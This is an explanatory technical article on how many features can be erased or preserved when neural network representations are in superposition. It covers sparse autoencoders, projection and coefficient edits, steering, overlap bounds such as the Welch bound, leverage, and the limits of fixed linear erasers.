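# How many features can be erased or preserved at once when representations are in superposition

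## Features, superposition and the kinds of edit

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers, called an activation, that the next layer takes as its input. Interpretability researchers try to work out which properties of the input those numbers represent, such as that a text is in French or mentions a dog, and then to remove or strengthen some properties while leaving the rest unchanged. For example, an engineer may want to keep a classifier from using gender to predict someone's profession, or make an image generator unable to draw a particular subject. But networks appear to represent far more properties than an activation has numbers, so the representations overlap and editing one can disturb others. How many properties an engineer can edit at once depends on the kind of edit, how many properties are present in a given input, and whether the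 rest must be preserved exactly or only roughly.

### Activations as sums of directions

Most work on the subject starts from a simple model. Treat an activation of width $d$ as a vector $h$ with $d$ entries. Suppose the network represents $F$ features, where a feature is a property of the input with a numerical value $x_i$ on each input, zero when the property is absent. Each feature has a fixed vector $w_i$, its feature direction, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

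$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_F w_F = Wx.$$

The dictionary is the $d$-by-$F$ matrix $W$ whose columns are the feature directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) popularised this picture in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They point out that a feature can be a very complicated function of the input, since only the last step, from feature values to activation, has to be linear.

The assumption that features are directions fails in some cases. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are), and lists counterexamples to the strong form: language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some recurrent networks encode a token's position in concentric layers. Whether a linear readout works also depends on which property one calls the feature.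 In one network trained on the board game Othello, linear readouts distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my" stones from "yours" with 99% accuracy. This literature counts features by counting directions, so its counts omit whatever a network stores on curves.

A $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if $F$ exceeds $d$, at least two feature directions must have a nonzero inner product. Representing more features than dimensions is called superposition, and a dictionary with more columns than rows is overcomplete. Sometimes the architecture alone guarantees superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives two examples. The image classifier ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000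 vocabulary entries from an activation of width 4,096. For the middle layers of a model, $F$ is unknown.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as overlap between features where some decoder can still recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. The decoder requirement is sensible because it is easy to fit overlapping vectors into a small space but hard to recover the feature values from them.

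The simplest way to read a feature is an inner product. Pick a readout vector $v_i$ for feature $i$ and compute

$$v_i\cdot h = (v_i\cdot w_i)\,x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(v_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j.$$

The part containing $x_i$ is the signal, and the sum is interference from all the other features. The readout vector can differ from the feature direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the example of a "cat" direction and a "happy" direction that are not perpendicular. Both values can still be recovered perfectly if the cat readout is perpendicular to the happy direction and the happy readout is perpendicular to the cat direction. This method works for up to $d$ linearly independent directions. With more than $d$ directions, no choice of readout vectors removes all the interference.

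Superposition is workable because features are sparse. Feature $j$ interferes only on inputs where $x_j$ is nonzero, and most features are absent from most inputs; $k$ denotes the number active on a given input. A nonlinear step can reduce interference further. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes negative interference. Interference therefore depends on both the angles between directions and the pattern of activity, and *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) measures it from the two together.

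Nobody knows the true dictionary of a trained network, so researchers estimate one, often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This small network turns an activation into a long list of mostly zero values, $z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}})$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and then rebuilds the activation as $\hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$. It is trained to rebuild activations accurately from few nonzero entries. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the learned dictionary, in the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses 65,536 latents on the language model Gemma 2 2B and allows 20 to be active at a time. A latent is only an estimate of a feature, and Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE can score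 well on standard tests while splitting one feature across several latents.

### Kinds of edit

Suppose the aim is to get rid of feature 1. Projection erasure removes a fixed subspace from every activation. For a single unit direction $u$ the edited activation is

$$h' = h - u\,(u\cdot h),$$

an operation that *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) lists under the name directional ablation. The subtraction happens whether or not feature 1 is present. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes the thorough version, which repeats it at every layer. Other methods pick what to remove statistically. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) reviews several of them. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the direction the classifier used, and repeats until linear classifiers fail. LEACE (least-squares concept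 erasure) gets to the same point while changing the activations as little as possible.

A coefficient edit begins with an estimate. The editor computes $\hat x_1$ from the activation and replaces only that contribution with a chosen value $c$:

$$h' = h + (c-\hat x_1)\,w_1,$$

with $c=0$ for removal. An SAE supplies both ingredients, since its encoder detects and its decoder generates, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses it in this way, "clamping" a latent to a set value. The result can be strikingly local. Whenever the latent for the name Mike was active, Miller and colleagues exchanged it for one associated with the prefix "aqua". The model then solved a word problem about Aquaman writing letters to his friends, and still got the correct total of 624 pages. They had first retrained both the SAE and the model to keep the latents' directions nearly perpendicular, so this is a favourable case.

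Steering is cruder. It adds the same multiple of a chosen direction on every input, $h' = h + c\,s$, without estimating how strongly the feature is already present. A shift large enough to cancel feature 1 where it is strong will overshoot where it is weak or absent.

All of these edits act on activations while the model runs, whereas changes to weights persist. *SALVE* (2025) uses the same SAE directions to make both a permanent change to the network's parameters and a steering vector that has no effect once removed. *Steer2Edit* (2026) pairs each weight matrix it edits with a steering vector from the same layer. The categories overlap. For example, if a matrix $A$ produces the activation, replacing $A$ with $(I-uu^\top)A$ makes projection erasure permanent.

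But a weight edit can also leave the activation unchanged and disable only the part of the network that outputs the feature. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained small autoencoders to stop outputting one feature while keeping the weights that produced the activation fixed. Detection of the feature fell to 0.505, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, raised it to 0.815, because the feature was still in the activation. Anyone counting "erased" features therefore has to specify whether the count includes features hidden in this way.

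### What counts as damage

Collateral damage is change to features or behaviour that the editor meant to leave alone. There are at least three ways to measure it, and they can give different results.

The geometric question is how much length a bystander feature's direction loses when another feature's direction is projected out. Samanta and colleagues show that if two unit directions have inner product $\rho$, projecting out one leaves the other with squared length $1-\rho^2$. A perpendicular direction therefore keeps its full length, while an exactly opposite one ($\rho=-1$) is removed entirely.

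Readout error is the change an edit causes in the measured values of other features. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines collateral damage similarly, as the average of $(f\cdot(h'-h))^2$ over non-target feature directions $f$. Readout error is a separate problem from lost length. Multiplying the edited activation by a constant can restore its length, but it cannot separate two features that the edit has pushed onto the same line.

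Users care about how an edit affects behaviour, including whether it causes wrong answers, garbled images or needless refusals. Nguyen and colleagues report that, on the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT, adding a steering vector strongly enough to succeed 30–40% of the time came with a 10–20% drop in performance. Their geometric measure tracked such losses closely in another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a correlation with accuracy stronger than −0.9 across six benchmarks. That is encouraging for predicting damage from geometry, though it covers one model and one family of edits. The edited model still has to be run to check its behaviour, because a network may not use a feature that an edit ruins and may rely heavily on one that the edit shifts slightly.

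### Three features in a plane

It is common to say that superposition makes damage unavoidable. *Spectral Superposition* (2026), for instance, describes features as sharing directions, so that modifying one inevitably perturbs others. A case small enough to work out by hand shows when this is true. Take $d=2$ and $F=3$, with three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

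Small networks sometimes learn this triangle in training without being designed to. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses it to store colours. The three vectors stand for red, green and blue, and each colour has a value between 0 and 1. Every pair of vectors has inner product $-\tfrac12$, which is the best that three unit vectors in a plane can achieve.

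Now erase red by projection. This sets the first coordinate of every activation to zero, so green's direction becomes $(0,\sqrt3/2)$ and blue's becomes $(0,-\sqrt3/2)$. Each keeps $1-(\tfrac12)^2=\tfrac34$ of its squared length. Losing a quarter is the milder part of the damage, because rescaling would undo it. The worse part is that green and blue, formerly 120 degrees apart, are now exact opposites on a single line. An edited activation contains only their difference:

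$$h'=\left(0,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\,(x_2-x_3)\right).$$

Full green plus full blue used to give the point $(-1,0)$. After the edit it gives zero, the same as no colour at all.

Erasing green as well leaves nothing. The red and green directions span the plane, so any linear map that sends both to zero sends every vector in the plane to zero, including blue, since $w_3=-(w_1+w_2)$.

A skewed projection can erase one feature and preserve a second exactly, but it changes the third. It sends $w_1$ to zero and leaves green's direction, $w_2$, unchanged. It also sends blue's direction, $w_3$, to $-w_2$, which is 60 degrees away from $w_3$, and stretches some activations by about 15%.

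When only one colour is ever present at a time, a coefficient edit can remove it exactly. The editor estimates the three values by taking the activation's inner products with $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ and replacing negative results with zero. An input with red at strength $t$ has activation $t\,w_1$, which gives inner products of $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$ and estimates of $t$, $0$ and $0$. These estimates are exactly right at any strength, a property of this arrangement that Shi and colleagues also derive. Subtracting $t\,w_1$ then removes the red completely. If the input has only green or only blue, the estimate for red is zero, so the editor subtracts nothing and the activation does not change. Each edit would still be exact if all three features were chosen for removal.

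The directions overlap as much as before. Projection caused its damage on green-only and blue-only inputs, which contained no red to remove. Using the estimate avoids that damage.

Estimating a feature's value is harder when more features are active. If red and green are both 1, the recipe above estimates each at $\tfrac12$ and removes only half the red. When Ivanitskiy and colleagues allow at most two of the three features to be present, the activation still determines the colour uniquely, so a better estimator can fix this. When all three can be present, no estimator can be right for every colour, because different colours can have the same activation. In their example, a dark red with values $(\tfrac13,0,0)$ and a medium salmon with values $(1,\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$ both have the activation $(\tfrac13,0)$. Subtracting $\tfrac13 w_1$ is correct for the dark red. The same subtraction fails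 for the salmon because it gives the zero vector, which in this code also represents every shade of grey, and grey contains red.

Sparsity constrains what an editor can write as well as read. If only green is on, at 1, and an editor switches on red and blue at 1, the three contributions cancel, and the edited activation is indistinguishable from one with no features on.

### Which number to ask for

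The triangle splits the question of how many features can be erased or preserved at once into questions with different answers. Here $q$ is the number of features edited and $r$ is the number that must stay exact.

1. How many features can a fixed linear map erase while all the others stay exact? In the triangle, none: holding green and blue in place holds red in place too.
2. How large can $q$ be if only $r$ chosen features have to stay exact? The triangle allows one erased and one kept.
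3. How large can $q$ be if every other feature may change slightly, and how does the error grow with $q$? Two dimensions are too cramped to be a guide here, because wider activations permit much smaller overlaps.
4. On a single input with $k$ active features, how many values can an editor estimate and change before the estimates, or the edited activation itself, become ambiguous?

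## How much overlap the dimensions force

A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so feature directions can overlap much less than the triangle's ½, but $F$ and $d$ alone still set a minimum overlap.

### The minimum average overlap

Let $W$ be the matrix whose columns $w_1,\dots,w_F$ are feature directions of length one in $d$ dimensions, with $F>d$. Their inner products form the $F$-by-$F$ matrix $G=W^\top W$, whose $(i,j)$ entry is $w_i\cdot w_j$. Every diagonal entry is 1, so the trace of $G$, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues, is $F$. The eigenvalues are all nonnegative, and at most $d$ of them are nonzero because $W$ has only $d$ rows and $G$ therefore has rank at most $d$.

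So at most $d$ eigenvalues share a total of $F$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of their squares is smallest when they share it equally. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is also the sum of the squares of all the entries in $G$, so

$$F^2=\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{d}\lambda_m\Big)^2\le d\sum_{m=1}^{d}\lambda_m^2=d\sum_{i,j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2.$$

The diagonal contributes exactly $F$ to the last sum. Subtracting it, and dividing by the $F(F-1)$ entries off the diagonal, gives the Welch bound:

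$$\text{mean squared overlap}\ \ge\ \frac{F-d}{d(F-1)}.$$

The largest overlap is at least as big as the root of this average, so the coherence of the dictionary is at least $\sqrt{(F-d)/(d(F-1))}$.

The average meets the bound exactly when all $d$ eigenvalues equal $F/d$, or equivalently when $WW^\top=(F/d)I$. Mathematicians call such a set of vectors a unit-norm tight frame. Its directions cover the space evenly, in the sense that any unit vector's squared inner products with the $F$ directions add up to $F/d$. The triangle of red, green and blue is a tight frame, and its squared overlaps are all ¼, which equals the bound for $F=3$ and $d=2$.

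A tight frame can still contain pairs that overlap heavily. Shi and colleagues use the example of five directions arranged as a regular pentagon. Their mean squared overlap is 0.375, the lowest possible, and its square root is 0.61, yet some pairs have inner products of magnitude 0.81. The worst pair reaches the bound only in an equiangular tight frame, where every pair overlaps equally. Such frames are rare. Unless $F$ is $d+1$ or $2d$, one can exist only if the reciprocal of its coherence is an odd integer. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use this old theorem in their proofs.

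For a realistic case, take the dictionary that Miller and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B, with $d=2{,}304$ and $F=65{,}536$. The minimum mean squared overlap is

$$\frac{65{,}536-2{,}304}{2{,}304\times 65{,}535}\approx 0.000419,$$

which is a root-mean-square overlap of about 0.0205, or an angle of 88.8 degrees. The reciprocal of 0.0205 is about 48.87, so no equiangular tight frame has this shape, and at least one pair must overlap more than that.

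The minimum overlap depends only weakly on the number of features. With twice as many features as dimensions, the minimum root-mean-square overlap at this width is 0.0147. With infinitely many, it would be $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.0208. Random directions also have overlaps of typical size $1/\sqrt d$. At the Gemma shape, the best possible arrangement therefore has a mean squared overlap less than 4% below that of random directions.

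The worst pair behaves differently because its overlap can keep growing as features are added. Miller and colleagues list versions of the Welch bound for higher powers of the overlaps. The fourth-power version constrains coherence only when $F$ exceeds $d(d+1)/2$, about 2.7 million at this width. Above that, the minimum coherence it allows rises towards 0.0248 as $F$ grows.

Suppose a network reads each feature with that feature's own direction. If an editor raises one feature's value by 1, the readout of another feature shifts by the overlap between the two, typically about 0.02 in a dictionary near the bound. If the editor changes $q$ features by 1 each, with random signs, the shifts partly cancel, and the typical size of their sum is $0.0205\sqrt q$, about 0.2 for a hundred edits. If all hundred shifts had the same sign, they would add up to about 2, twice the size of each edit.

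Editing one feature also shifts many others. On average, the squared shifts that a unit edit causes in all the other features add up to at least $F/d-1$, about 27.4 here. Miller and colleagues bound how far the output after an edit of size $\delta$ can be from the output of an ideal edit, assuming a decoder that reads each feature with that feature's own direction. One term in their bound is proportional to $\delta^2$ times the sum of squared shifts. Training a dictionary to be more orthogonal therefore tightens the bound, but the Welch bound keeps that term above zero. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the damage, and the real damage may be much smaller.

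### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit

A common explanation of superposition is that a high-dimensional space holds exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions. This claim concerns the largest overlap between any two directions, so it needs a separate calculation from the one for the average overlap. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) calls a set of unit vectors $\varepsilon$-quasi-orthogonal if every pairwise inner product is between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. In $d$ dimensions, the largest such set has $d$ vectors when $\varepsilon=0$. For any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero, the maximum size grows exponentially with $d$, which Kainen and Kůrková discovered in 1993, according to *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018).

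Later work showed that random vectors usually do the job. *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) derives how many one can draw. Most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator relative to any given point, and the fraction of directions whose overlap with a given vector exceeds $\varepsilon$ is roughly $e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. But $N$ vectors form about $N^2/2$ pairs, and every pair has to pass. The chance of that is at least about

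$$\exp\!\left(-N^2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}\right),$$

which stays reasonable until $N$ reaches about $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$. At exactly that number the estimate is 37%. An engineer who wants 99% certainty has to settle for a tenth as many vectors.

Choosing the vectors carefully gives a larger number of them. A packing argument, which *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) attributes to Kainen and Kůrková, shows that at least $e^{d\varepsilon^2/2}$ suitable vectors exist. At $d=2{,}304$ the two formulas give the following counts.

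| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Random vectors, $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$ | Carefully chosen vectors, $e^{d\varepsilon^2/2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 18 |
| 0.10 | 317 | 100,000 |
| 0.15 | 425,000 | 180 billion |
| 0.20 | 10 billion | $10^{20}$ |

Halving the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the random count from 10 billion to 317, fewer than the 2,304 orthogonal directions the space must contain. The random formula falls below $d$ when $\varepsilon$ is under about 0.116, and the packing formula falls below it when $\varepsilon$ is under about 0.082. At those tolerances the formulas are too weak to be informative, and the true maximum is larger than either formula gives.

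*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) examines this gap at the widths of real language models. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard source for the "exponentially many" claim, states that any set of points can be mapped linearly into fewer dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them. Applied directly in 768 dimensions, even with a loose tolerance of ⅓, it guarantees only 13 nearly orthogonal vectors. The guarantee is this weak because the lemma covers arbitrary sets of points, which is much harder than finding one good set of directions. Upper limits based on surface area are also loose, permitting around $10^{116}$ exactly orthogonal vectors in 768 dimensions, where the true maximum is 768.

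So Luisto searched by computer for sets of vectors with small overlaps. One method drew twice as many random vectors as needed and discarded the worst half. Another treated the vectors as particles that repel one another and spread out. The best result for 8,000 vectors in 2,048 dimensions had a largest overlap of 0.0525, a tolerance at which the packing formula guarantees only 17 vectors. No arrangement of that many vectors in that many dimensions can have a largest overlap below the Welch bound of 0.019, and the search came within a factor of three of it.

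Even these searches don't reach the lowest possible overlap. Luisto mentions that the vector $(1,1,1,\dots)/\sqrt{768}$ overlaps every coordinate axis by less than 0.04. A Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually perpendicular, extends this idea. One exists for size 768, and its rows, scaled to unit length, combine with the 768 axes to give 1,536 directions with no overlap above $1/\sqrt{768}\approx0.036$, compared with 0.041 for Luisto's best search result with 1,500 vectors.

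"Exponentially many" therefore describes how the number of features can grow with width when the tolerance stays fixed. It doesn't guarantee that a network of a given width has room for many features at a small tolerance. It also limits only the overlap between pairs of features, while interference in an activation adds up across all the active ones. At a tolerance of 0.2, five active features that all overlap a sixth with the same sign can produce as much interference as the sixth feature's own signal. However many directions fit, the space still has $d$ linear dimensions, so $d$ independent linear erasures remove everything in it.

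For a random dictionary of the Gemma shape, the root-mean-square overlap would be about 0.021, but the largest overlap among some two billion pairs would be about 0.13. Projecting out one feature's direction would typically remove about 0.04% of another feature's squared length, but nearly 2% for the pair with the largest overlap.

### Separate readout vectors

So far, each readout has used the feature's own direction. Readout vectors chosen separately from the feature directions can remove all interference among up to $d$ linearly independent features, and they might also help when there are more features than dimensions.

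Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that the same minimum applies. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the readout vectors, and let $M=V^\top W$, so that $M_{ij}=v_i\cdot w_j$. Suppose each readout has a gain of one, $v_i\cdot w_i=1$, so a feature on its own is read at its true strength. Then $M$ again has trace $F$ and rank at most $d$, but it need not be symmetric, so the proof uses singular values instead of eigenvalues. The trace is at most the sum of the singular values, and at most $d$ of those are nonzero. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives $F^2\le d\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}^2$ as before, so the mean squared interference coefficient is at least $(F-d)/(d(F-1))$. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that frame theorists study this quantity under the name "cross frame potential".

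The condition on the gains is essential, as Borobia and colleagues illustrate with the triangle. Shrinking the three readout vectors to 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20 of their length reduces the largest interference coefficient from ½ to 1/20, which appears to be far below the bound. But the signals shrink too, and dividing each readout by its gain brings the largest coefficient back to ½. An editor using the first shrunken readout would estimate a feature of strength 1 as 0.1, and subtracting that estimate would leave nine tenths of the feature in place.

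Suppose only one feature is active at a time, always at strength 1, and a linear readout must report every feature's value to within $\delta$. Borobia and colleagues prove that if $\delta$ is below ½, then $\delta/(1-\delta)$ is at least the square root of the Welch bound. For the Gemma shape, this means $\delta$ is at least 0.020 for any linear readout. In the triangle, by contrast, adding a ReLU after the readout recovers single-feature inputs exactly.

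### The best readout for one feature

The bound covers every dictionary with $F$ features, so a particular dictionary may be unable to reach it. How well the best linear readout performs on a given feature depends on how the other features' directions are arranged around that feature's direction.

Assume that the feature directions span the whole space, and look for the vector $v$ that reads feature $i$ with a gain of one and collects as little as possible from the rest. Write $S=WW^\top$. The sum of $(v\cdot w_j)^2$ over all the features is $v^\top S v$, and feature $i$ itself contributes exactly 1, so the task is to minimise

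$$v^\top S v-1\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad v\cdot w_i=1.$$

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero makes $v$ a multiple of $S^{-1}w_i$, and the condition on the gain fixes the multiple:

$$v_i=\frac{S^{-1}w_i}{\ell_i},\qquad \ell_i=w_i^\top S^{-1}w_i.$$

The number $\ell_i$ is the leverage of the feature. Substituting the solution back gives $v_i^\top S v_i=1/\ell_i$, so the least possible sum of squared interference coefficients is

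$$\frac{1}{\ell_i}-1.$$

Engineers have used the same calculation since 1969 to point an array of antennas or microphones at one source while suppressing others. At a leverage of 1, a linear readout can isolate the feature completely. At a leverage of ½, the squared interference coefficients add up to 1, which equals the squared signal.

The features' leverages sum to $d$, because $\sum_i w_i^\top S^{-1}w_i$ is the trace of $S^{-1}S$, the $d$-by-$d$ identity. Giving one feature more leverage therefore leaves less for the others. In the triangle, $d$ is 2 and the three features have equal leverage, ⅔ each. Each has a residual of ½, for a total of 1.5. If a network instead gave red its own axis, $(1,0)$, and put both green and blue on $(0,1)$, red would have leverage 1 and no interference. Green and blue would each have leverage ½ and a residual of 1, so the total residual would rise to 2,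 and no method could tell green from blue.

This is a general rule: any unevenness in leverage raises the total. With $c=d/F$ for the average leverage, Borobia and colleagues derive the identity

$$\sum_{i=1}^{F}\frac{1}{\ell_i}-\frac{F^2}{d}=\sum_{i=1}^{F}\frac{(\ell_i-c)^2}{c^2\,\ell_i}.$$

The left side is the amount by which the dictionary's total residual exceeds the Welch minimum. The right side is zero when all leverages are equal and positive otherwise. In the example with green and blue on one axis, both sides equal ½. Features with small leverage get the most weight because $\ell_i$ is in the denominator, so a few poorly separated features can account for most of the excess.

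The identity undermines some researchers' view that closeness to the bound is a sign that training found an efficient arrangement. Borobia and colleagues drew seven random, untrained dictionaries with between 4.5 and 85 times as many features as dimensions, and the mean squared interference of all seven was within 0.05% of the minimum. They also measured leverage in dictionaries fitted to trained models and found it less even. Finally, they constructed a dictionary that reaches the bound exactly but is useless for editing, by repeating the same $d$ perpendicular axes several times. Every feature has the same leverage, so the mean squared interference is as low as it can be, but several features share each direction, and an editor cannot erase one without erasing its copies.

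### Capacity, and the cost of a simple readout

Leverage describes the best linear readout. A similar score describes the simplest one, which reads each feature with its own direction. Shi and colleagues define the capacity of a feature as

$$C_i=\frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes $j=i$. Elhage and colleagues had earlier called the same quantity feature dimensionality. It is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all the others and falls as overlap increases. A feature in a pair of opposite directions has capacity ½, in a triangle ⅔, in a tetrahedron ¾ and in a pentagon ⅖.

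The leverage calculation implies that the features' capacities sum to at most $d$. Reading a feature with its own direction, scaled to a gain of one, gives squared interference coefficients that sum to $1/C_i-1$. The best readout gives $1/\ell_i-1$, which cannot be larger, so $C_i$ is at most $\ell_i$, and the leverages sum to $d$. A feature's capacity can be well below its leverage. For example, two directions at 45 degrees in a plane each have a capacity of ⅔ but a leverage of 1, because suitable readout vectors separate them perfectly. Low capacity therefore indicates interference under the simplest readout, which a better readout may remove.

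How much better can a linear readout be over a whole dictionary? Shi and colleagues compare total reconstruction errors in a case where every feature varies independently around zero with the same variance $\sigma^2$. Reading each feature with its own direction gives an expected squared error, summed over the features, of at least

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{F(F-d)}{d}.$$

The best linear readout can reduce this to $\sigma^2(F-d)$, since a matrix of rank $d$ can match the $F$-by-$F$ identity in only $d$ of its $F$ dimensions. For a tight frame both values are exact, so the simplest readout has $F/d$ times the error of the best one, or 28 times for the Gemma shape.

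In a tight frame, the best linear readout is the simple one multiplied by $d/F$, or 0.035. All the improvement comes from shrinking the estimates, and the ratio of interference to signal does not change. In this setting, the simple readout has an error of $27.4\,\sigma^2$ per feature and the best linear readout has an error of $0.965\,\sigma^2$, barely better than the $\sigma^2$ from a readout that always outputs zero. The shrunken readout is also of little use for a coefficient edit, because on an input with one active feature it would remove only 3.5% of that feature.

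These figures are so poor because all 65,536 features vary at once, unlike the sparse inputs that make superposition workable. If the features are correlated so that their values vary only within a $d$-dimensional subspace, a linear readout may recover all of them without error. The bounds also do not apply to nonlinear decoders, or measure how much an error in a feature's value changes the network's answers.

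Linear theory alone cannot capture the benefit of sparsity. Borobia and colleagues show that the expected squared error of a linear readout with a gain of one depends on the feature values only through their second moments, the averages of the products $x_ix_j$. A set of inputs with twenty strong features each can have the same second moments as a set with thousands of weak ones. Every such readout then has the same average error on both sets, even if a nonlinear decoder could recover the strong features exactly and would fail on the weak ones.

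## What a fixed linear eraser can remove and keep

A fixed linear eraser multiplies every activation by the same matrix. Most published methods for removing a concept from activations work this way, apart from an added constant, and much of what they can do follows from elementary linear algebra. Edits that depend on which features are active avoid some of the limits of a fixed eraser on inputs with few active features.

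### The exact count

Suppose a matrix $A$ sends $q$ feature directions to zero and leaves $r$ others unchanged. Let $E$ be the span of the first group (all weighted sums of its directions), and let $K$ be the span of the second. Because $A$ is linear, it sends everything in $E$ to zero and leaves everything in $K$ unchanged. A vector $v$ in both spans must satisfy $Av=0$ and $Av=v$, so $v=0$. Such a matrix can therefore exist only if $E$ and $K$ have no vector in common except zero.

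If the two spans meet only at zero, the matrix exists, because every vector in their combined span splits in exactly one way into a part from $E$ and a part from $K$. We can define $A$ to remove the $E$ part, keep the $K$ part, and leave anything perpendicular to both unchanged.

Two subspaces that meet only at zero have dimensions that add up to at most $d$. If the directions within each group are linearly independent, the limit is

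$$q+r\le d.$$

The Gemma dictionary has 65,536 feature directions in 2,304 dimensions. A fixed linear eraser could remove 100 features and keep 2,204 others exact, provided those 2,304 directions are linearly independent. The remaining 63,232 features are not guaranteed to be preserved. The limit applies to dimensions, so a thousand features in the same 50-dimensional subspace use only 50 of the 2,304.

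If the retained features span the whole space, $A$ must be the identity matrix and erases nothing. $A$ can erase one feature and preserve all the others exactly only if that feature's direction lies outside the span of the others, or equivalently, if the feature has leverage 1. No feature meets this condition in an overcomplete dictionary whose leverage is spread evenly.

The same limit applies if the eraser $A$ moves the retained features and a later matrix $B$ restores them, because the product $BA$ then erases one group of features and leaves the other unchanged.

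### Noise near the limit

The skewed, or oblique, projection that meets these demands can be a bad edit well before the budget runs out. Take one erased unit direction $e$ and one retained unit direction $u$ at an angle $\theta$, and let $n$ be the unit vector perpendicular to $e$ in their plane, so that $u=\cos\theta\,e+\sin\theta\,n$. Since $Ae=0$ and $Au=u$,

$$An=\frac{u}{\sin\theta}.$$

Anything in the activation that points along $n$, whether noise or a third feature, comes out $1/\sin\theta$ times as long. This factor is 1.15 at the triangle's 120 degrees, 5.8 at 10 degrees, and 57 at 1 degree.

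With groups of features, $\theta$ is the smallest angle between any vector in $E$ and any vector in $K$. It can be small even if every pair of individual features is nearly perpendicular, because a weighted sum of many erased directions can come close to a weighted sum of many retained ones. For random directions in a wide space, with as many features retained as erased, random-matrix theory puts the largest stretch at about

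$$\frac{d}{d-q-r}.$$

At a width of 2,304, erasing 100 features and preserving 100 others stretches no vector by more than about 10%. The maximum stretch rises to a factor of 2 with 576 features in each group, and to 7.6 with 1,000 in each. To erase and preserve features exactly with tolerable noise, an engineer has to keep $q+r$ well below $d$.

### The approximate count

Suppose instead that every other feature may change a little. The natural edit is then the orthogonal projection that removes the span of the $q$ chosen directions. The average change to the other features is easy to calculate when the dictionary is a unit-norm tight frame, for which $WW^\top=(F/d)I$.

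Let $\Pi$ be the orthogonal projection onto the erased span. Feature $j$ loses $\lVert \Pi w_j\rVert^2$ of its squared length. Summed over all $F$ features, the loss is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{F}\lVert \Pi w_j\rVert^2=\operatorname{tr}(\Pi WW^\top)=\frac{F}{d}\operatorname{tr}\Pi=\frac{qF}{d},$$

because the trace of a projection equals the dimension it projects onto. The $q$ erased features account for exactly 1 each. Subtracting them and dividing by the number of features left gives

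$$\text{average squared length lost}=\frac{q(F-d)}{d(F-q)}.$$

It makes no difference which $q$ features the engineer picks, as long as their directions are independent. With $q=1$ the formula is the Welch bound. At the Gemma shape it gives these values:

| Features erased, $q$ | Average loss of squared length for the rest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 500 | 21% |
| 1,152 | 49% |
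| 2,304 | 100% |

When $F$ is much larger than $d$, the loss is close to $q/d$, the share of dimensions removed. Each erasure adds about the same small loss, but erasing just 3.5% of the features this way removes all of them.

The formula gives the average loss, which can be spread very unevenly across features. For random directions, the loss is fairly even. When 100 features are erased, a typical remaining feature loses 4.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, and the most affected of the roughly 65,000 loses around 7%. The dictionary of repeated perpendicular axes has the same average, but all of the loss falls on copies of the erased features. In a dictionary that isn't a tight frame, the total loss also depends on which features are erased, and is larger when they come from a crowded region than from a sparse one.

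Erasure also increases the overlap between the features that survive. Erasing half the dimensions of a random dictionary and rescaling what is left raises the typical overlap between two surviving features from about 0.021 to 0.029, a factor of $\sqrt2$. Most pairs of features would still be well separated for a later layer that could adapt to the shorter vectors, but a frozen later layer receives each feature at about half its former squared length.

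### Erasing a labelled concept

An engineer who wants to remove gender from a model's activations seldom knows its feature direction, but more often has a set of labeled activations. LEACE works from those, and Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that it erases gender with the smallest possible change to the activations.

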